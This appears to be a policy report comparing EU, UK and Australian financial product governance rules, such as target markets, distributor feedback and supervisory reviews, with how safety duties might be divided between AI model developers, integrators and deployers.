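# Dividing Safety Duties Between AI Model Developers and Deployers: Lessons from Financial Product Governance

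## Two supply chains and the problem of divided responsibility

Product governance is the branch of financial regulation that covers how firms design products, decide whom they are for and check afterwards who bought them. Its rules give separate duties to the firm that creates an investment or insurance policy and the firm that sells it. Regulators in the UK, the EU and Australia developed these rules between 2007 and 2023, after scandals in which ordinary savers and borrowers bought products that did not suit them. General-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which other firms can build into many systems, also reach the public through a chain of companies. Lawmakers have to decide what each company in that chain should be responsible for.

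In both supply chains, judging whether a product will harm a particular person requires knowledge of the product and of the person, and usually no single firm has both. A fund manager knows what a fund holds, what it charges and how it might behave in a falling market, but has usually never met the people whose savings go into it. The adviser who recommends the fund knows the client's age, income and plans, but often understands the fund much less well. Similarly, the company that trains an AI model has its test results and can study its general behaviour, while a retailer that uses the model to sort job applications knows the job and the applicants.

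### Who does what in each chain

A fund manager sets up an ordinary investment fund, a platform (a website where people buy and hold funds) lists it, a financial adviser recommends it and a saver puts money in. The fund manager is the manufacturer, a firm that creates, develops, designs or issues a product. The platform and the adviser are distributors, firms that offer, recommend or sell a product to clients. British regulators have also called the manufacturer a "provider", and Australian law uses "issuer". The *Joint Position on Manufacturers' Product Oversight & Governance Processes* (2013), from the EU's three financial supervisory bodies, the European Supervisory Authorities, also counts any regulated firm that changes or combines existing products as a manufacturer.

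In the AI chain, the model developer trains and releases a general-purpose model. An integrator builds an application on that model, such as a tool that screens CVs. The deployer, such as a retailer with vacancies to fill, uses the application in its own work or offers it to its customers. The application's output then helps or harms the affected person, here the job applicant. In the EU's AI Act, the model developer is called the model's provider and the integrator a downstream provider.

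Real supply chains are often more complicated. Engler and Renda (2022), in *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, define the AI value chain as the organisational process that takes an individual system from development into use, and they distinguish seven arrangements of it. A warehouse company that writes its own software to allocate tasks to its staff is both developer and deployer. A bank may hire a contractor to build a fraud detection system and then run the system itself, which makes the bank responsible for something it did not make and may not fully understand.

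The comparison between the two chains is an imperfect analogy and has no legal force. The integrator has no exact financial equivalent. It passes another firm's product towards the public, as a distributor does, but it also makes something new, so under the European supervisors' definition it looks more like a second manufacturer. The people at the end of each chain also differ. A saver chooses to buy a fund and has a contract with someone, whereas a job applicant has usually made no such choice and may not know that a model was involved.

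The largest difference is the range of uses. A fund has a purpose that its manager can write down. Küspert, Moës and Dunlop (2023), in *The value chain of general-purpose AI*, point out that general-purpose models have no settled purpose by definition, and cite OpenAI's figures of more than 600 GPT-3 applications on the market, covering over 100 intended purposes. Even at that early stage of the industry, no developer could have known each use in detail.

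### Why checks at the point of sale came to seem inadequate

For a long time regulators left product design to firms. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), the UK's financial regulator until 2013, described its old approach in the discussion paper *Product Intervention* (2011). The FSA had assumed that most retail products suited somebody, so its job was to stop them from reaching the wrong people. It relied on fair selling practices and on disclosure, the information firms must by law give customers.

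The results were poor. The FSA's chairman, Adair Turner, counted about £11.8 billion in compensation for pension mis-selling, about £3 billion for mortgage endowments (investment plans meant to pay off a home loan) and £195 million for split capital investment trusts. Complaints then grew about payment protection insurance, which was supposed to cover loan repayments if the borrower fell ill or lost a job. The UK's financial ombudsman received 1,832 new complaints about it in 2006–07 and 31,066 two years later. The European Supervisory Authorities recorded that the compensation scheme had reached £12 billion by June 2013.

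These cases went wrong at different points in the supply chain. Payment protection insurance was both badly designed and badly sold. Firms often added a single premium to the loan, made it hard to switch, pressured buyers and sold policies to people who could never have claimed. Self-certified mortgages are a more useful example for a divided chain. Lenders meant them for a niche of self-employed borrowers, but at the height of the market more than half of sales went to people in ordinary employment. A product that is defensible for its intended customers can still do harm when distributors sell it to others.

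Australia had a similar history. The Financial System Inquiry's *Final report* (2014), a government review, put the losses from a decade of investment failures at more than A$5 billion, or A$4 billion after compensation and recoveries, spread over more than 80,000 consumers. At one firm, Storm Financial, clients close to retirement had borrowed to invest and could cover large losses only by selling the family home. The Inquiry concluded that poor design and distribution had played a significant role, among other factors.

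The FSA attributed disclosure's failure to protect these people partly to the market. People rarely buy a pension or a mortgage, so they learn little from their mistakes, and a bad product may look fine for years. Advisers on commission had reasons to keep quiet. The Australian and Dutch conduct regulators, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) and the Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM), later assembled evidence on how people read and choose. Their report *Disclosure* (2019) cites experiments by the economist Pete Lunn and colleagues, in which people became strikingly bad at telling good deals from bad ones once they had to weigh more than two or three features. Highly numerate participants did only slightly better. In some settings disclosure made matters worse, for instance by increasing trust in advisers with a conflict of interest.

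ASIC and AFM caution that each case study is specific to its product and context, and they describe disclosure as "necessary, but not sufficient". The evidence therefore supports adding duties further up the chain, but not dropping the checks at the end.

The FSA also had two practical reasons for moving its supervision upstream to product design. Supervision at the point of sale tends to find a problem after customers have lost money, and by then more firms have copied the product. Often, fewer firms design products than sell them, so intervening early takes fewer resources. The second reason seems to apply to AI, where one model can support hundreds of applications, although it doesn't establish whether the model's developer knows enough to intervene well.

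### From guidance to binding rules

The first attempt to set out each party's duties came before most of this reckoning. In July 2007 the UK regulator, the FSA, published a guide to accompany its *Responsibilities of providers and distributors for the fair treatment of customers* (2007). Its successor, the Financial Conduct Authority, took over the guide, and the text in the FCA's *Responsibilities of Providers and Distributors for the Fair Treatment of Customers* (2013) assigns tasks by role. A manufacturer should identify the types of customer the product is likely to suit, stress-test the product, give distributors information they can understand, and compare actual sales with the plan. A distributor should ask for more information where it needs it, and should not sell a product it does not understand well enough. The guide was not binding, but spelled out what the regulator's general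 principles, such as treating customers fairly, already implied.

The FCA wrote in the guide that a manufacturer with concerns about how its product was selling should act, for example by no longer using a particular sales channel. But it also wrote that no firm had to "police" any other firm in the chain. Presumably a manufacturer was meant to watch the pattern of sales without supervising the sellers, though the line between the two is not obvious.

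The guide also covered firms that make components which another company later packages into a product for the public. The FCA accepted that a component maker would not always be expected to know whether its work would reach retail customers. The maker still had to use due skill, care and diligence in design, and normally had to avoid misleading the company it supplied. This is probably the closest parallel in the older financial material to the position of a model developer. The comparison is limited because, unlike a component of an investment product, a language model does not do a fairly predictable job wherever it is used.

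The FSA's guidance to firms on product design did little to change how it supervised them. By 2011 it had conceded that, in practice, it still concentrated on the point of sale. It now proposed to examine how firms designed and targeted products, but not to approve each product in advance. It thought pre-approval would risk stifling innovation and take a great deal of supervisory effort, and that customers might mistake it for an endorsement.

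The EU made the division of duties binding for investments through its revised Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II), which has applied to manufacturers and distributors since January 2018. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, explains in its *Guidelines on MiFID II product governance requirements* (2023) that firms must identify a target market for each product, which is the group of end customers whose needs, characteristics and objectives it fits. Firms must also sell the product in a way consistent with that market and review both periodically.

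Australia's regime followed on 5 October 2021, six months late because of the pandemic. The Financial System Inquiry had compared it with self-regulation and with testing each buyer of a complex product at the point of sale. Industry groups objected that the firm issuing a product would struggle to judge whom it suited, and that costs would rise or choice would shrink. The Inquiry thought that basing the duty on existing good practice and scaling it to the product would address the concern about cost. Under the resulting law, as set out in ASIC's *Product design and distribution obligations* (2020), an issuer that cannot identify an appropriate target market cannot offer the product at all. Issuers and distributors must each take reasonable steps to keep sales consistent with the issuer's published description of that market, but they need not assess every buyer's personal circumstances.

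The UK's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, reaches furthest along the chain. It covers firms with no direct relationship with the retail customer, from those that originate a product to those that service it after the sale. *Consumer Duty* (2026), a consultation paper the FCA published in June, credits the Duty with an estimated £4 billion a year in extra interest on easy-access savings. That figure concerns pricing and is little evidence of whether splitting duties between firms works. The paper's findings on that question are more mixed. Firms have found the flow of information along the chain one of the hardest parts of the Duty, and some wholesale firms have applied the Duty far more widely than the FCA intended.

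Even so, the FCA rejected making distributors alone responsible, saying this would risk undermining accountability across the chain and would not fix the flow of information. It proposes instead to let firms rely on each other more, and expects to make any final rules in the first quarter of 2027.

### How a model reaches other people

A fund manager can choose its sales channels, and a model developer can similarly choose how to release its model. The developer's choice has larger consequences because it determines how much the developer can see and change after release.

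The developer may offer the model in its own app, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. One company then trains the model, builds the application and deals with the user, much as a bank designs and sells its own savings accounts. The developer can change the model or its safeguards at any time, close accounts and, within the limits of its privacy terms, examine how people use the app. It still knows little about users beyond what they type, and less about what they do with the answers. If an employer buys the app for its staff, the employer becomes a deployer and knows things about the work that the developer does not.

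Other firms can reach the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the model and receive its output. The model stays on the developer's servers. According to Küspert and colleagues, this lets the developer set conditions for access, log use, look for patterns of misuse, respond to them and keep improving the model. The developer can see the requests and outputs, but not the rest of the integrator's product or the person whose application the software has rejected. Where a cloud company hosts the model and sells the access, the developer's view of use and its power to cut off a customer depend on its agreement with that company.

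A developer that offers its model through an API keeps control that the integrator lacks, and the integrator may have only limited means to test or retrain the model. While the AI Act was still a draft, Engler and Renda recommended that the law discourage API access to general-purpose models for high-risk systems. Otherwise, they argued, companies would sell systems that they could not fully observe, "let alone control".

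A developer can also release an open-weight model by publishing its weights, the numerical values that training produces, for anyone to download. The developer then needs no further contact with the people who run the model. With enough computing power, they can inspect the weights, alter them and pass the model on under the terms of its licence. The developer still decides, before release, how to train and test the model, what documentation to supply and what the licence forbids. Afterwards it can publish a better version, but it cannot recall the old one or see what others do with it. Küspert and colleagues add that the distinction between API access and open release is less clear in practice, because other developers often imitate a model first available through an API and release their version openly.

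### Which duties can firms divide?

Some duties look easy to split by role because each firm can do its part with what it already knows and controls. A developer can test a model for dangerous behaviour before release without knowing any particular job applicant, and a retailer that uses the model to screen CVs can tell applicants so without having access to the weights.

Duties are harder to divide when one firm has the information and another has the power to act on it. A retailer may notice that its screening tool keeps rejecting good candidates from one group, but only the integrator or the developer can find the cause. A developer may see odd traffic through its API but be unable to tell an abusive customer from a legitimate one with an unusual business. With open weights, the developer may learn of a fault but be unable to correct the copies already in use.

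By the standard in the British guide of 2007, a customer's experience should not depend on how many firms stand behind the product. Financial regulators have been trying to meet that standard for nearly twenty years. The question about their record, and then about AI, is which duties firms can divide by role and which fail once divided, leaving the person at the end of the chain harmed even though every firm has done its share.

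## How manufacturers and distributors define and review a target market

Under EU investment law, the manufacturer and the distributor both define a product's target market. The manufacturer first describes suitable customers in general terms, and the distributor then makes that description more concrete for its own clients. Once sales begin, both check who is actually buying the product, and the distributor reports some of its findings to the manufacturer.

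The duties come from two directives and a set of guidelines. MiFID II, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/65/EU* (2014), sets out the principles. Under Article 24(2), a manufacturer must take reasonable steps to ensure that a product reaches its target market, and a distributor must understand the products it offers and offer them only when this is in the client's interest. Article 16(3) covers regular reviews and the distribution strategy, meaning the sales channels and conditions through which a firm intends its product to reach its target market.

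Article 9 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2017/593* (2017) sets out the detailed duties of manufacturers, and Article 10 sets out those of distributors. ESMA explains in its guidelines how it expects firms to meet these duties. It published the final text in August 2023, and the guidelines have applied since that October. National supervisors must make every effort to comply with them and must give ESMA their reasons if they do not. The requirements apply proportionately, so firms may do less for an ordinary share than for a complicated product.

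### A six-year note on three shares

ESMA attached six case studies to its guidelines. One concerns a structured product, an investment whose payout follows a formula tied to other assets, and is complicated enough to show why each step exists. The product is a six-year note tied to the shares of a bank, an oil company and a technology company. An EU firm packages it, a company outside the European Economic Area issues it, and an investment bank with a low investment-grade credit rating supplies its components.

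Suppose a customer invests €10,000 and there are no costs. If all three shares end the six years above their starting prices, the customer gets the money back plus the average gain, so rises of 10%, 20% and 30% would bring €12,000. If at least one share ends below its starting price but none has fallen by more than half, the customer gets back €10,000, even if the other two have doubled. If any share has fallen by more than half, the customer bears the loss on the worst of the three. A 60% fall in the oil company's shares would leave €4,000, even if the other two had risen.

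The protection ends abruptly. The customer loses nothing if the worst-performing share finishes at exactly half its starting price, but loses €5,100 if it finishes one percentage point lower. The customer also depends on the investment bank staying solvent, however well the shares do.

### The manufacturer describes suitable customers

The manufacturer has to work out how the note could go wrong before deciding whom it suits. Article 9 requires a scenario analysis, which is an assessment of the risk of poor outcomes for customers and the circumstances in which they would occur. The directive gives four examples: markets fall, a firm involved in the product gets into financial difficulty, the product fails commercially, or demand is far higher than expected. For the note, the obvious cases are a steep fall in one share and the failure of the investment bank. ESMA expects the results to influence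 the target market. For instance, if a product's value is especially sensitive to bad markets, the manufacturer may have to confine it to customers with a higher tolerance for risk.

The manufacturer must also check that its charges suit the target market, do not undermine the expected return and are clear enough for those customers to understand. If the charges do not suit the target market, the manufacturer can change them, reconsider the target market or do both. Some firms told ESMA that costs were separate from deciding whom a product suits, and that existing disclosure rules already required scenario calculations. ESMA kept both the charges analysis and the scenario analysis in the process for every type of product the rules cover.

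Under Article 9, the manufacturer must also check for conflicts of interest each time it makes a product. The European Commission rules out designs driven by a "business model that relies on poor client outcomes to be profitable". For example, a firm that already held a large stake in the oil company could not design the note to pass its own risk to customers at their expense.

The manufacturer then identifies the potential target market, a general description of the customers the product suits. A manufacturer that sells through other firms rarely meets those customers, so Article 9 lets it rely on theoretical knowledge of the product and past experience with similar ones. ESMA lists five categories the description must cover and applies them to the note in a case study.

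| Category | What the manufacturer specifies | The six-year note |
|---|---|---|
| Client type | Retail clients, professional clients or eligible counterparties (a separate legal class for wholesale business) | All three |
| Knowledge and experience | What customers should understand and what they should have invested in before | Has invested directly in structured products; understands share prices, diversification, the limits of the protection and the credit risk of the investment bank |
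| Ability to bear losses | How much customers could afford to lose, and whether they might owe more than they put in | Can lock money away for six years and lose all of it |
| Risk tolerance | Customers' general attitude to investment risk, in clearly defined terms | Willing to risk the whole sum, and to give up diversification for limited protection |
| Objectives and needs | Customers' goals, how long they should expect to hold the product, and any sustainability aims it fits | Wants capital growth only, over six years; expects no share to end below half its starting price |

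The manufacturer has to use all five categories. It may go into less detail where a category matters little, and may add categories where these five are not enough. It may not merge them, even for a simple product. Some firms asked ESMA to allow this, but ESMA feared that they would then give some categories too little thought. The ability to bear losses and risk tolerance, for example, need separate thought because a wealthy person may be able to afford a total loss but be unwilling to risk one.

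Firms can automate part of this work by scoring products on measures such as volatility. Issuers of structured products argued for relying on numbers, saying that they had millions of products and that lengthy written assessments would be impractical. ESMA still requires some qualitative judgement, though it accepts that the result can be short.

Some of the criteria are also hard to check. A distributor can look up whether a client has held structured products before, but it has to ask whether the client expects all three shares to stay above half their starting prices. A client who has already decided to buy has an incentive to say yes.

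### Customers the product does not suit

The manufacturer also has to identify the negative target market, the customers for whom the product is not suitable. For the note, ESMA lists people who lack the necessary knowledge and experience, who may want their money back within six years, or who cannot tolerate the risks. The negative target market is usually small for a simple product and may be large for a complex one.

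Some people fall between the two groups. A retired client might meet every condition for the note except that she wants a regular income and the note offers only growth. She is outside the positive target market (the customers the product fits), but none of the case study's exclusions covers her. ESMA calls this a "grey" area. A manufacturer can remove it by treating everyone outside the positive target market as unsuitable. ESMA accepts this where the characteristics are direct opposites, such as speculation and a need for low risk.

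As an exception, firms do not have to exclude customers who have no interest in a product's environmental or social aims, because the Commission wanted such products to remain available to everyone.

A manufacturer may find that a product has no compatible target market, in which case it must not release the product. ESMA gives the example of contracts for difference, risky products on which it expects customers to lose money on average. It wants manufacturers either to restrict them to speculators who understand this and can afford the losses, or to conclude that no compatible target market exists. ESMA's advisory body of market participants and consumer representatives, the Securities and Markets Stakeholder Group, objected that a firm should stop such a product at the design stage, before it has anything to assess.

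### Clusters and sales channels

A large issuer may have thousands of products, many of them nearly identical. ESMA therefore allows clustering, in which a manufacturer defines one target market for a group of sufficiently similar products. The manufacturer should compare the products on factors such as risk, charges, borrowing, currency, ease of sale and any protection of capital. It then has to check and record that each product belongs to its cluster. The result should be close to what separate assessments would have produced.

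The more complex the products, the narrower the cluster should be, and ESMA expects firms to assess some products individually. Its draft gave certain structured products as an example. Issuers replied that their products were highly standardised and often differed only in features such as the term or the underlying share. ESMA deleted the example but kept the general expectation, so the maker of the six-year note would have to justify putting it in a cluster. A second note that protected customers only against falls of up to 30% would probably not belong in the same cluster, because the same fall in a share's price would cause very different losses on the two notes.

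The last decision before launch is how to sell the product. EU rules distinguish between services largely by how much the distributor has to find out about the client:

- With investment advice, the firm recommends a product and must first carry out a suitability assessment, which covers the client's knowledge, finances, objectives and tolerance for risk.
- In a non-advised sale with an appropriateness test, the client chooses the product and the firm checks only the client's knowledge and experience.
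- With execution-only service, which the rules reserve for simpler products, the firm carries out the client's order without either check.

For retail clients, ESMA concludes that the note should be sold only with advice, because an adviser can find out whether a client fits the target market. A manufacturer that can choose its distributors should also look for firms whose clients and services match the product. Supervisors have seen some manufacturers send distributors a questionnaire about their clients, sales methods and internal controls before signing an agreement, which ESMA lists as good practice. The manufacturer must then give distributors information about the target market, the suitable channels and its approval process. This information must be good enough for distributors to understand the product and sell it properly.

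### The distributor turns the description into a real group of clients

The distributor has to identify an actual target market by making the manufacturer's description more concrete, taking account of its own clients and services. ESMA expects it to do this before adding the product to its range, using the same five categories. It might replace a label such as "advanced investor" with the finer grades it already uses for its clients, or express risk tolerance as the percentage fall in value a client would accept.

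ESMA's case study ends with the manufacturer's decisions, so this example adds a hypothetical distributor. Suppose a regional bank has 10,000 clients who take investment advice and 30,000 who trade for themselves through its app. The bank knows from its records that 600 of the advised clients have held a structured product before. It might limit the note to those of the 600 who are unlikely to need the money within six years and would invest no more than 5% of their assets. The manufacturer could not have written that description because it does not know about these 600 clients.

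The bank cannot depart from the manufacturer's fundamental decisions. It must consider whether the manufacturer's target market fits its own clients, but it may keep the description unchanged if it concludes that no refinement is necessary. For a complex product, it should also decide whether it needs to see the underlying scenario and charging analyses. Many firms objected that these analyses contain confidential methods and that a distributor often has no contract with the manufacturer. ESMA answered that distributors only have to decide whether they need the documents. This leaves open what a bank should do if it needs them and the manufacturer refuses to provide them.

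The stakeholder group thought even this was a lot to expect. In its view, defining the actual target market was already an enormous task, and a distributor could only do a sanity check. The distributor would check whether the manufacturer's description was obviously wrong, and whether it fitted the distributor's clients or needed refining. This is probably a realistic account of what a firm with thousands of products can do, but it means both firms may miss a mistake that isn't obvious from the description.

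Some manufacturers, including many fund managers and foreign issuers, are not subject to MiFID II and may provide no target market. The distributor must then define one itself, using public documents that meet regulatory standards or information it obtains from the manufacturer. If it cannot get enough information, it must not sell the product. The stakeholder group complained that this excessively restricted Europeans' access to foreign investments and proposed letting clients buy such products at their own request, after a warning. ESMA replied that the directive made no such exception.

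When a product passes through several distributors, Article 10 gives ultimate responsibility for the distributor's duties to the one that deals directly with the client. When several firms design a product together, they identify a single target market and record their responsibilities in a written agreement.

### When the distributor knows almost nothing about the client

The bank can usually assess customers less fully through its app than through its advice service. A firm that sells without advice but tests appropriateness can usually assess only one of the five categories, knowledge and experience, and an execution-only firm usually cannot assess even that. Either firm may have other useful information, for instance from previously advising the same client, and ESMA expects it to use what is reasonably available. Without such information, neither firm can tell whether the person placing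 an order could afford to lose the money.

A firm in this position can leave the product out of its range, or it can let clients buy after warning them that it cannot fully assess whether the product is compatible with them. But ESMA says a firm should not sell a product without advice unless it can reasonably expect its sales methods to reach the target market in general. For a complex product, that may mean showing it only to clients who search for it, keeping it away from the top of search results, and avoiding paid influencers and game-like features that encourage trading.

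The stakeholder group warned that this would amount to a ban on selling riskier products without advice, because a firm that does not know its clients' profiles cannot predict whether it will reach the right ones. ESMA denied this and said that firms need not question every client in advance about all five categories. They have to choose a suitable sales method, check whether the product is generally reaching its target market, and change the method if it is not. The duty therefore concerns the overall pattern of sales, though a firm still needs some information about its clients to assess that pattern.

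Another of ESMA's case studies, on options (contracts that give their buyer the right to buy or sell an asset at a set price), shows how a trading platform could learn more about its clients. The platform sorts clients into basic and advanced accounts using all five categories, and basic accounts offer no options. To buy an option, a client with an advanced account must pass a test on how options work, read a description of the target market for that use, and actively confirm that it fits them. To sell options, which can lead to unlimited losses, the client must pass another test, sign an agreement and answer further questions. ESMA still prefers advised sales for options. The platform collects much of the information an adviser would, but it still relies heavily on what clients tell it about themselves.

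### Changing the sales channel, and checking each client

A distributor can be more or less cautious than the manufacturer. If its clients have little experience or unstable finances, for example, it might offer a product only with advice, even though the manufacturer was content for clients to buy it on their own. The regional bank, on the other hand, could sell the six-year note through its app to a small group of experienced clients, although the manufacturer intended it only for advised sales. ESMA allows this after the bank has thoroughly analysed the product and the clients, and requires the bank to report the decision to the manufacturer.

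The manufacturer can't veto the change under these rules, so the bank has the final decision on its own sales methods. But the manufacturer can consider the report when it reviews the product and chooses future distributors, and it can end the relationship. With the report, the manufacturer can also object before many customers have bought the product. This helps more if the report arrives quickly, but the guidelines set no deadline for it.

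ESMA treats defining the target market as a separate duty that comes before the adviser's assessment of each client and does not replace it. A suitability assessment concerns one client and one recommendation. When the bank defines a target market, it decides whether to stock the note, which services may offer it, and what sales budgets and staff bonuses should encourage. If the bank has told its advisers to sell 5,000 notes when only 600 clients could plausibly fit, the advisers will be under great pressure to judge the note suitable for clients who don't.

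The individual assessment can justify a sale outside the target market. An adviser who considers the client's whole portfolio may recommend a product to diversify, spreading risk across different investments, or to hedge, offsetting a risk the client already has. For example, the retired client who wants income might put a small amount into the note because the rest of her money is in bonds.

But an adviser cannot use diversification or hedging to justify ignoring the client type or the client's knowledge and experience. Some firms objected that advisers exist to bridge gaps in a client's understanding. ESMA answered that diversification may reduce the risk of loss but does not make a complex product easier to understand. ESMA is more flexible about portfolio management, where the firm makes the investment decisions itself.

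### What each firm reviews after the sale

Manufacturers and distributors must both review products regularly to check that they still fit their target market and are reaching it. The firms decide how often to review a product based on its complexity and novelty. ESMA tells them to consider changes in the product and the market, as well as evidence about sales, such as complaints, client surveys, online trading behaviour and sales outside the target market.

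A manufacturer must also review a product before issuing more of it if it knows of an event that could materially affect the risk to investors. It must identify in advance the crucial events that would change the risk or expected return. The directive's examples include the crossing of a threshold that alters the return and doubts about an issuer's solvency. Both apply to the six-year note, whose manufacturer would want to know if the oil company's shares had fallen by 45% or the investment bank had lost its investment-grade rating.

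When such an event occurs, the manufacturer must take appropriate action. The European Commission lists options including informing clients or distributors, stopping further issues, changing the approval process, discussing different sales methods with a distributor, ending the relationship with that distributor and informing the regulator. Most of these protect future customers. People who already hold the note may receive better information, but the list does not include buying their notes back.

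The distributor has to review the target market only while it offers, sells or recommends the product, so its duty can end before its clients' investment does. If the bank stops selling the note after three months, it no longer has to review the target market, although its clients may hold the note for nearly six more years. But it has to do a review if it later advises one of them to keep the note, because that is also a recommendation. Several firms considered even this review pointless, since a target market is meant to guide new sales, but ESMA kept the requirement.

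### What the manufacturer hears back

The manufacturer's own review depends on information that only distributors have. Under Article 10, distributors must give the manufacturer information on sales and, where appropriate, on the results of their own reviews. This can include the channels they used, the types of client who bought, the share of sales outside the target market and a summary of complaints. Distributors can usually report totals rather than individual sales, but they should give details of an individual product if, for instance, they conclude that its target market was wrong.

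The industry argued that manufacturers should have to ask distributors for the information they need, and that routine reports to every manufacturer would produce a lot of data of little value. ESMA decided that distributors must volunteer relevant information, because supervisors had found in 2021 that distributors often waited to be asked. ESMA conceded a smaller point. It removed the draft guidelines' example of distributors sending questionnaires to clients who bought without advice, after respondents said this would be expensive and yield unreliable answers. It still insisted that firms need enough information to draw reliable conclusions.

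Distributors should generally report sales outside the target market to the manufacturer if they may matter to its review, especially if they keep happening. They need not report a sale outside the positive target market if it was made for diversification or hedging and suited the client's whole portfolio or the risk being hedged. Sales into the negative target market should be rare and need a stronger justification. Distributors should report these sales to the manufacturer and disclose them to the client, even when the purpose is diversification or hedging.

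Suppose the regional bank sells 300 notes in a year, 30 of them outside the positive target market. Of those 30 buyers, 26 wanted income. Their advisers sold the note to 20 of them for diversification and to six for some other reason. The remaining four buyers might need their money within six years, which puts them in the negative target market. The bank must report the sales to these four and should probably report the six made for other reasons, but it can leave out the 20 made for diversification. The manufacturer would then hear of ten of the 30 sales.

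If the manufacturer had defined the negative target market as everyone outside the positive one, the bank would have had to report all 30. The manufacturer's choice before launch therefore affects how much it can learn afterwards. The exemption is sensible because a sale that suits a client's portfolio does not indicate a fault in the product. But the manufacturer would presumably want to know if most buyers were people it had never had in mind, even if an adviser had a good reason for each sale.

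ESMA sets no percentage threshold for excessive sales outside the target market. If a distributor learns that such sales have become "a significant phenomenon", it should consider whether the target market was wrong or the sales method unsuitable. Some firms use software to block orders from outside the target market, for instance when a retail client with basic knowledge tries to buy a product intended for very experienced investors. ESMA lists this as good practice but does not require it.

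### Common templates and the cost of detail

Staff at a platform that sells thousands of products from hundreds of manufacturers can't read a separate written description of each, so the industry has agreed on standard data templates. Manufacturers use the European MiFID Template (EMT) to describe a product's target market to distributors. Distributors send sales information back in the European Feedback Template (EFT), which comes from FinDatEx, a joint body of European financial trade associations. With agreed fields and terms, a distributor's software can compare products with client records and count the sales that fall outside a target market.

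The stakeholder group wanted ESMA to use the same terms as the templates wherever possible. ESMA welcomed the standards but said they should follow the rules, not the other way round. Their terms do not always match. The EMT, for example, refers to a minimum investment horizon, whereas ESMA wants an expected holding period, stated for instance in years. Firms asked ESMA to adopt the template's term, partly because a share or fund has no natural end date, but ESMA declined.

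This argument about wording reflected a larger disagreement about how detailed a target market should be. A more detailed target market should exclude more of the people a product would harm. The stakeholder group accepted that, but warned that detail could create "closed shops", in which only distributors from the manufacturer's own corporate group could fully understand and apply its descriptions. Using the six-year note as an example, it said that if manufacturers specified "experience with direct investment in structured products", and equally specific experience for other products, the knowledge category alone could need 10 to 15 subdivisions.

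A bank that makes and sells its own notes can record exactly those details about its clients. An independent adviser who offers products from 50 manufacturers has to match 50 sets of criteria with client records not designed for the purpose. The group feared that independent firms would give up, leaving customers with less choice and less independent advice. It also argued that more detail makes feedback harder. Distributors can easily count sales to "basic" and "advanced" investors and send the totals to every manufacturer, but they cannot do this if each manufacturer defines experience differently.

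ESMA replied that the Delegated Directive requires a sufficiently detailed target market, and that firms may use less detail for simple products. It added that the case studies were not templates but did show the level of detail it expected. It also said that supervisors had not found firms restricting their product range too much, and that the greater danger was that complex products would reach the mass market.

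This answers only part of the objection. Proportionality helps an independent adviser who advises on ordinary shares, but the group's example was a complex product, for which ESMA wants the most detail. The supervisors' finding was about how many products clients could buy, not whether independent distributors can compete with integrated groups. Neither side offered figures on competition, so the group's prediction remains plausible but untested.

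Manufacturers can partly solve this problem by leaving some details to distributors. The stakeholder group gave currency risk as an example. Whether a product in dollars exposes a customer to exchange rates depends on where the customer lives. A manufacturer would therefore need a different description for each currency, while a local distributor already knows whether its customers are exposed. ESMA still asks manufacturers to consider currency risk where the product's disclosure document mentions it, but lets them limit extra categories to essential ones so that information can pass easily to distributors outside their corporate group.

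### The Retail Investment Strategy has not changed these rules

The EU came close to also requiring a test of "value for money". In 2023 the Commission proposed its Retail Investment Strategy, a package of changes to investor protection law, and in December 2025 negotiators reached a provisional agreement. The package included a directive that would amend MiFID II and the rules for funds and insurance (European Commission, 2025). Manufacturers and distributors would have had to assess value for money partly by comparing a product with similar ones, according to the law firm Linklaters' *EU Retail Investment Strategy*. The law firm CMS's *EU Retail Investment Strategy* says that products that failed the cost test were not supposed to be approved for sale.

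The European Parliament rejected that directive on 12 November 2026. It did adopt a separate regulation on key information documents, the short disclosures given to retail investors (European Parliamentary Research Service, *Plenary round-up*, 2026). The directive has gone back to the Council, which represents the member states' governments.

The result was a surprise. Members objected both to too much bureaucracy and to too little protection, according to the Rhein-Zeitung's *EU-Parlament stimmt gegen neue Schutzregeln für Kleinanleger* (2026). The Social Democrats voted against the agreement because they thought it did not put the protection of small investors first, according to the Austrian party SPÖ (2026). Mulder (2026) reports in *EU Friday*, a newsletter critical of the vote, that the fund industry's association, EFAMA, had asked members to reject the agreement because it feared that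 firms selling across borders would face a different regime from each national supervisor.

The existing duties therefore continue. The European Commission lists the Delegated Directive as in force, in a version dated 22 November 2022, when the sustainability requirements began to apply. A manufacturer still has to check whether its charges suit the target market, but does not have to check whether a similar product costs less. ESMA considers it good practice for a distributor to compare the cost of a new product with that of products already in its range, and to reject the new one if it costs more but is otherwise much the same.

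## What European and British supervisors found

Six FCA and ESMA reviews from 2018 to 2026 examined how firms carry out these duties for investments, insurance and other retail products. Most firms had written down a target market, but it was often too vague to affect who bought the product. Manufacturers learned little about their actual customers, and insurers that discovered a problem with a product usually left it on sale.

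### How the supervisors gathered their evidence

The earliest of the six reviews covered high-risk contracts for difference. The FCA examined 19 firms that provided them and 15 that sold them to the public, either with advice or as part of a managed portfolio. It reported the results in *Providers and distributors of contracts for difference (CFD) products* (2018), a letter to chief executives dated a week after MiFID II took effect. The FCA had judged the firms by its general principles and its older guide for providers and distributors, so the letter describes practice just before MiFID II's binding rules applied.

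For the FCA's *MiFID II* (2021), supervisors visited eight asset managers, whose groups managed between £2 billion and more than £100 billion. They studied one fund at each manager, and the eight funds together were worth about £7 billion. Platforms sold all eight to the public, with and without advice. The UK's product governance rules apply to fund managers only as guidance, though the FCA expects managers to consider them carefully.

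In the same year, ESMA coordinated an exercise in which 26 national authorities examined 214 firms. These were 115 credit institutions, which are mostly banks, and 99 investment firms (ESMA, 2022). ESMA classes 15 of them as manufacturers, 122 as distributors and 73 as both, and does not account for the other four. Only 88 of the firms made products, so the exercise is better evidence about distributors than about manufacturers. Authorities mostly read documents, and several also inspected firms by video because of the pandemic. The detailed findings are in ESMA's *Review of the Guidelines on MiFID II product governance requirements* (2022), the consultation paper that led to the current guidelines.

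The FCA's *Product Oversight and Governance thematic review* (2024), on insurance, is the most informative review for a chain in which duties are divided between firms. The FCA examined 28 manufacturers and 39 distributors across ten types of product, such as motor, travel and income protection insurance. The 22 general insurers among the manufacturers had 107 million policies between them. The FCA looked at 56 products from the manufacturer's side, and for 47 of them it also looked at one of the distributors, which let it compare what the two firms knew about the same product.

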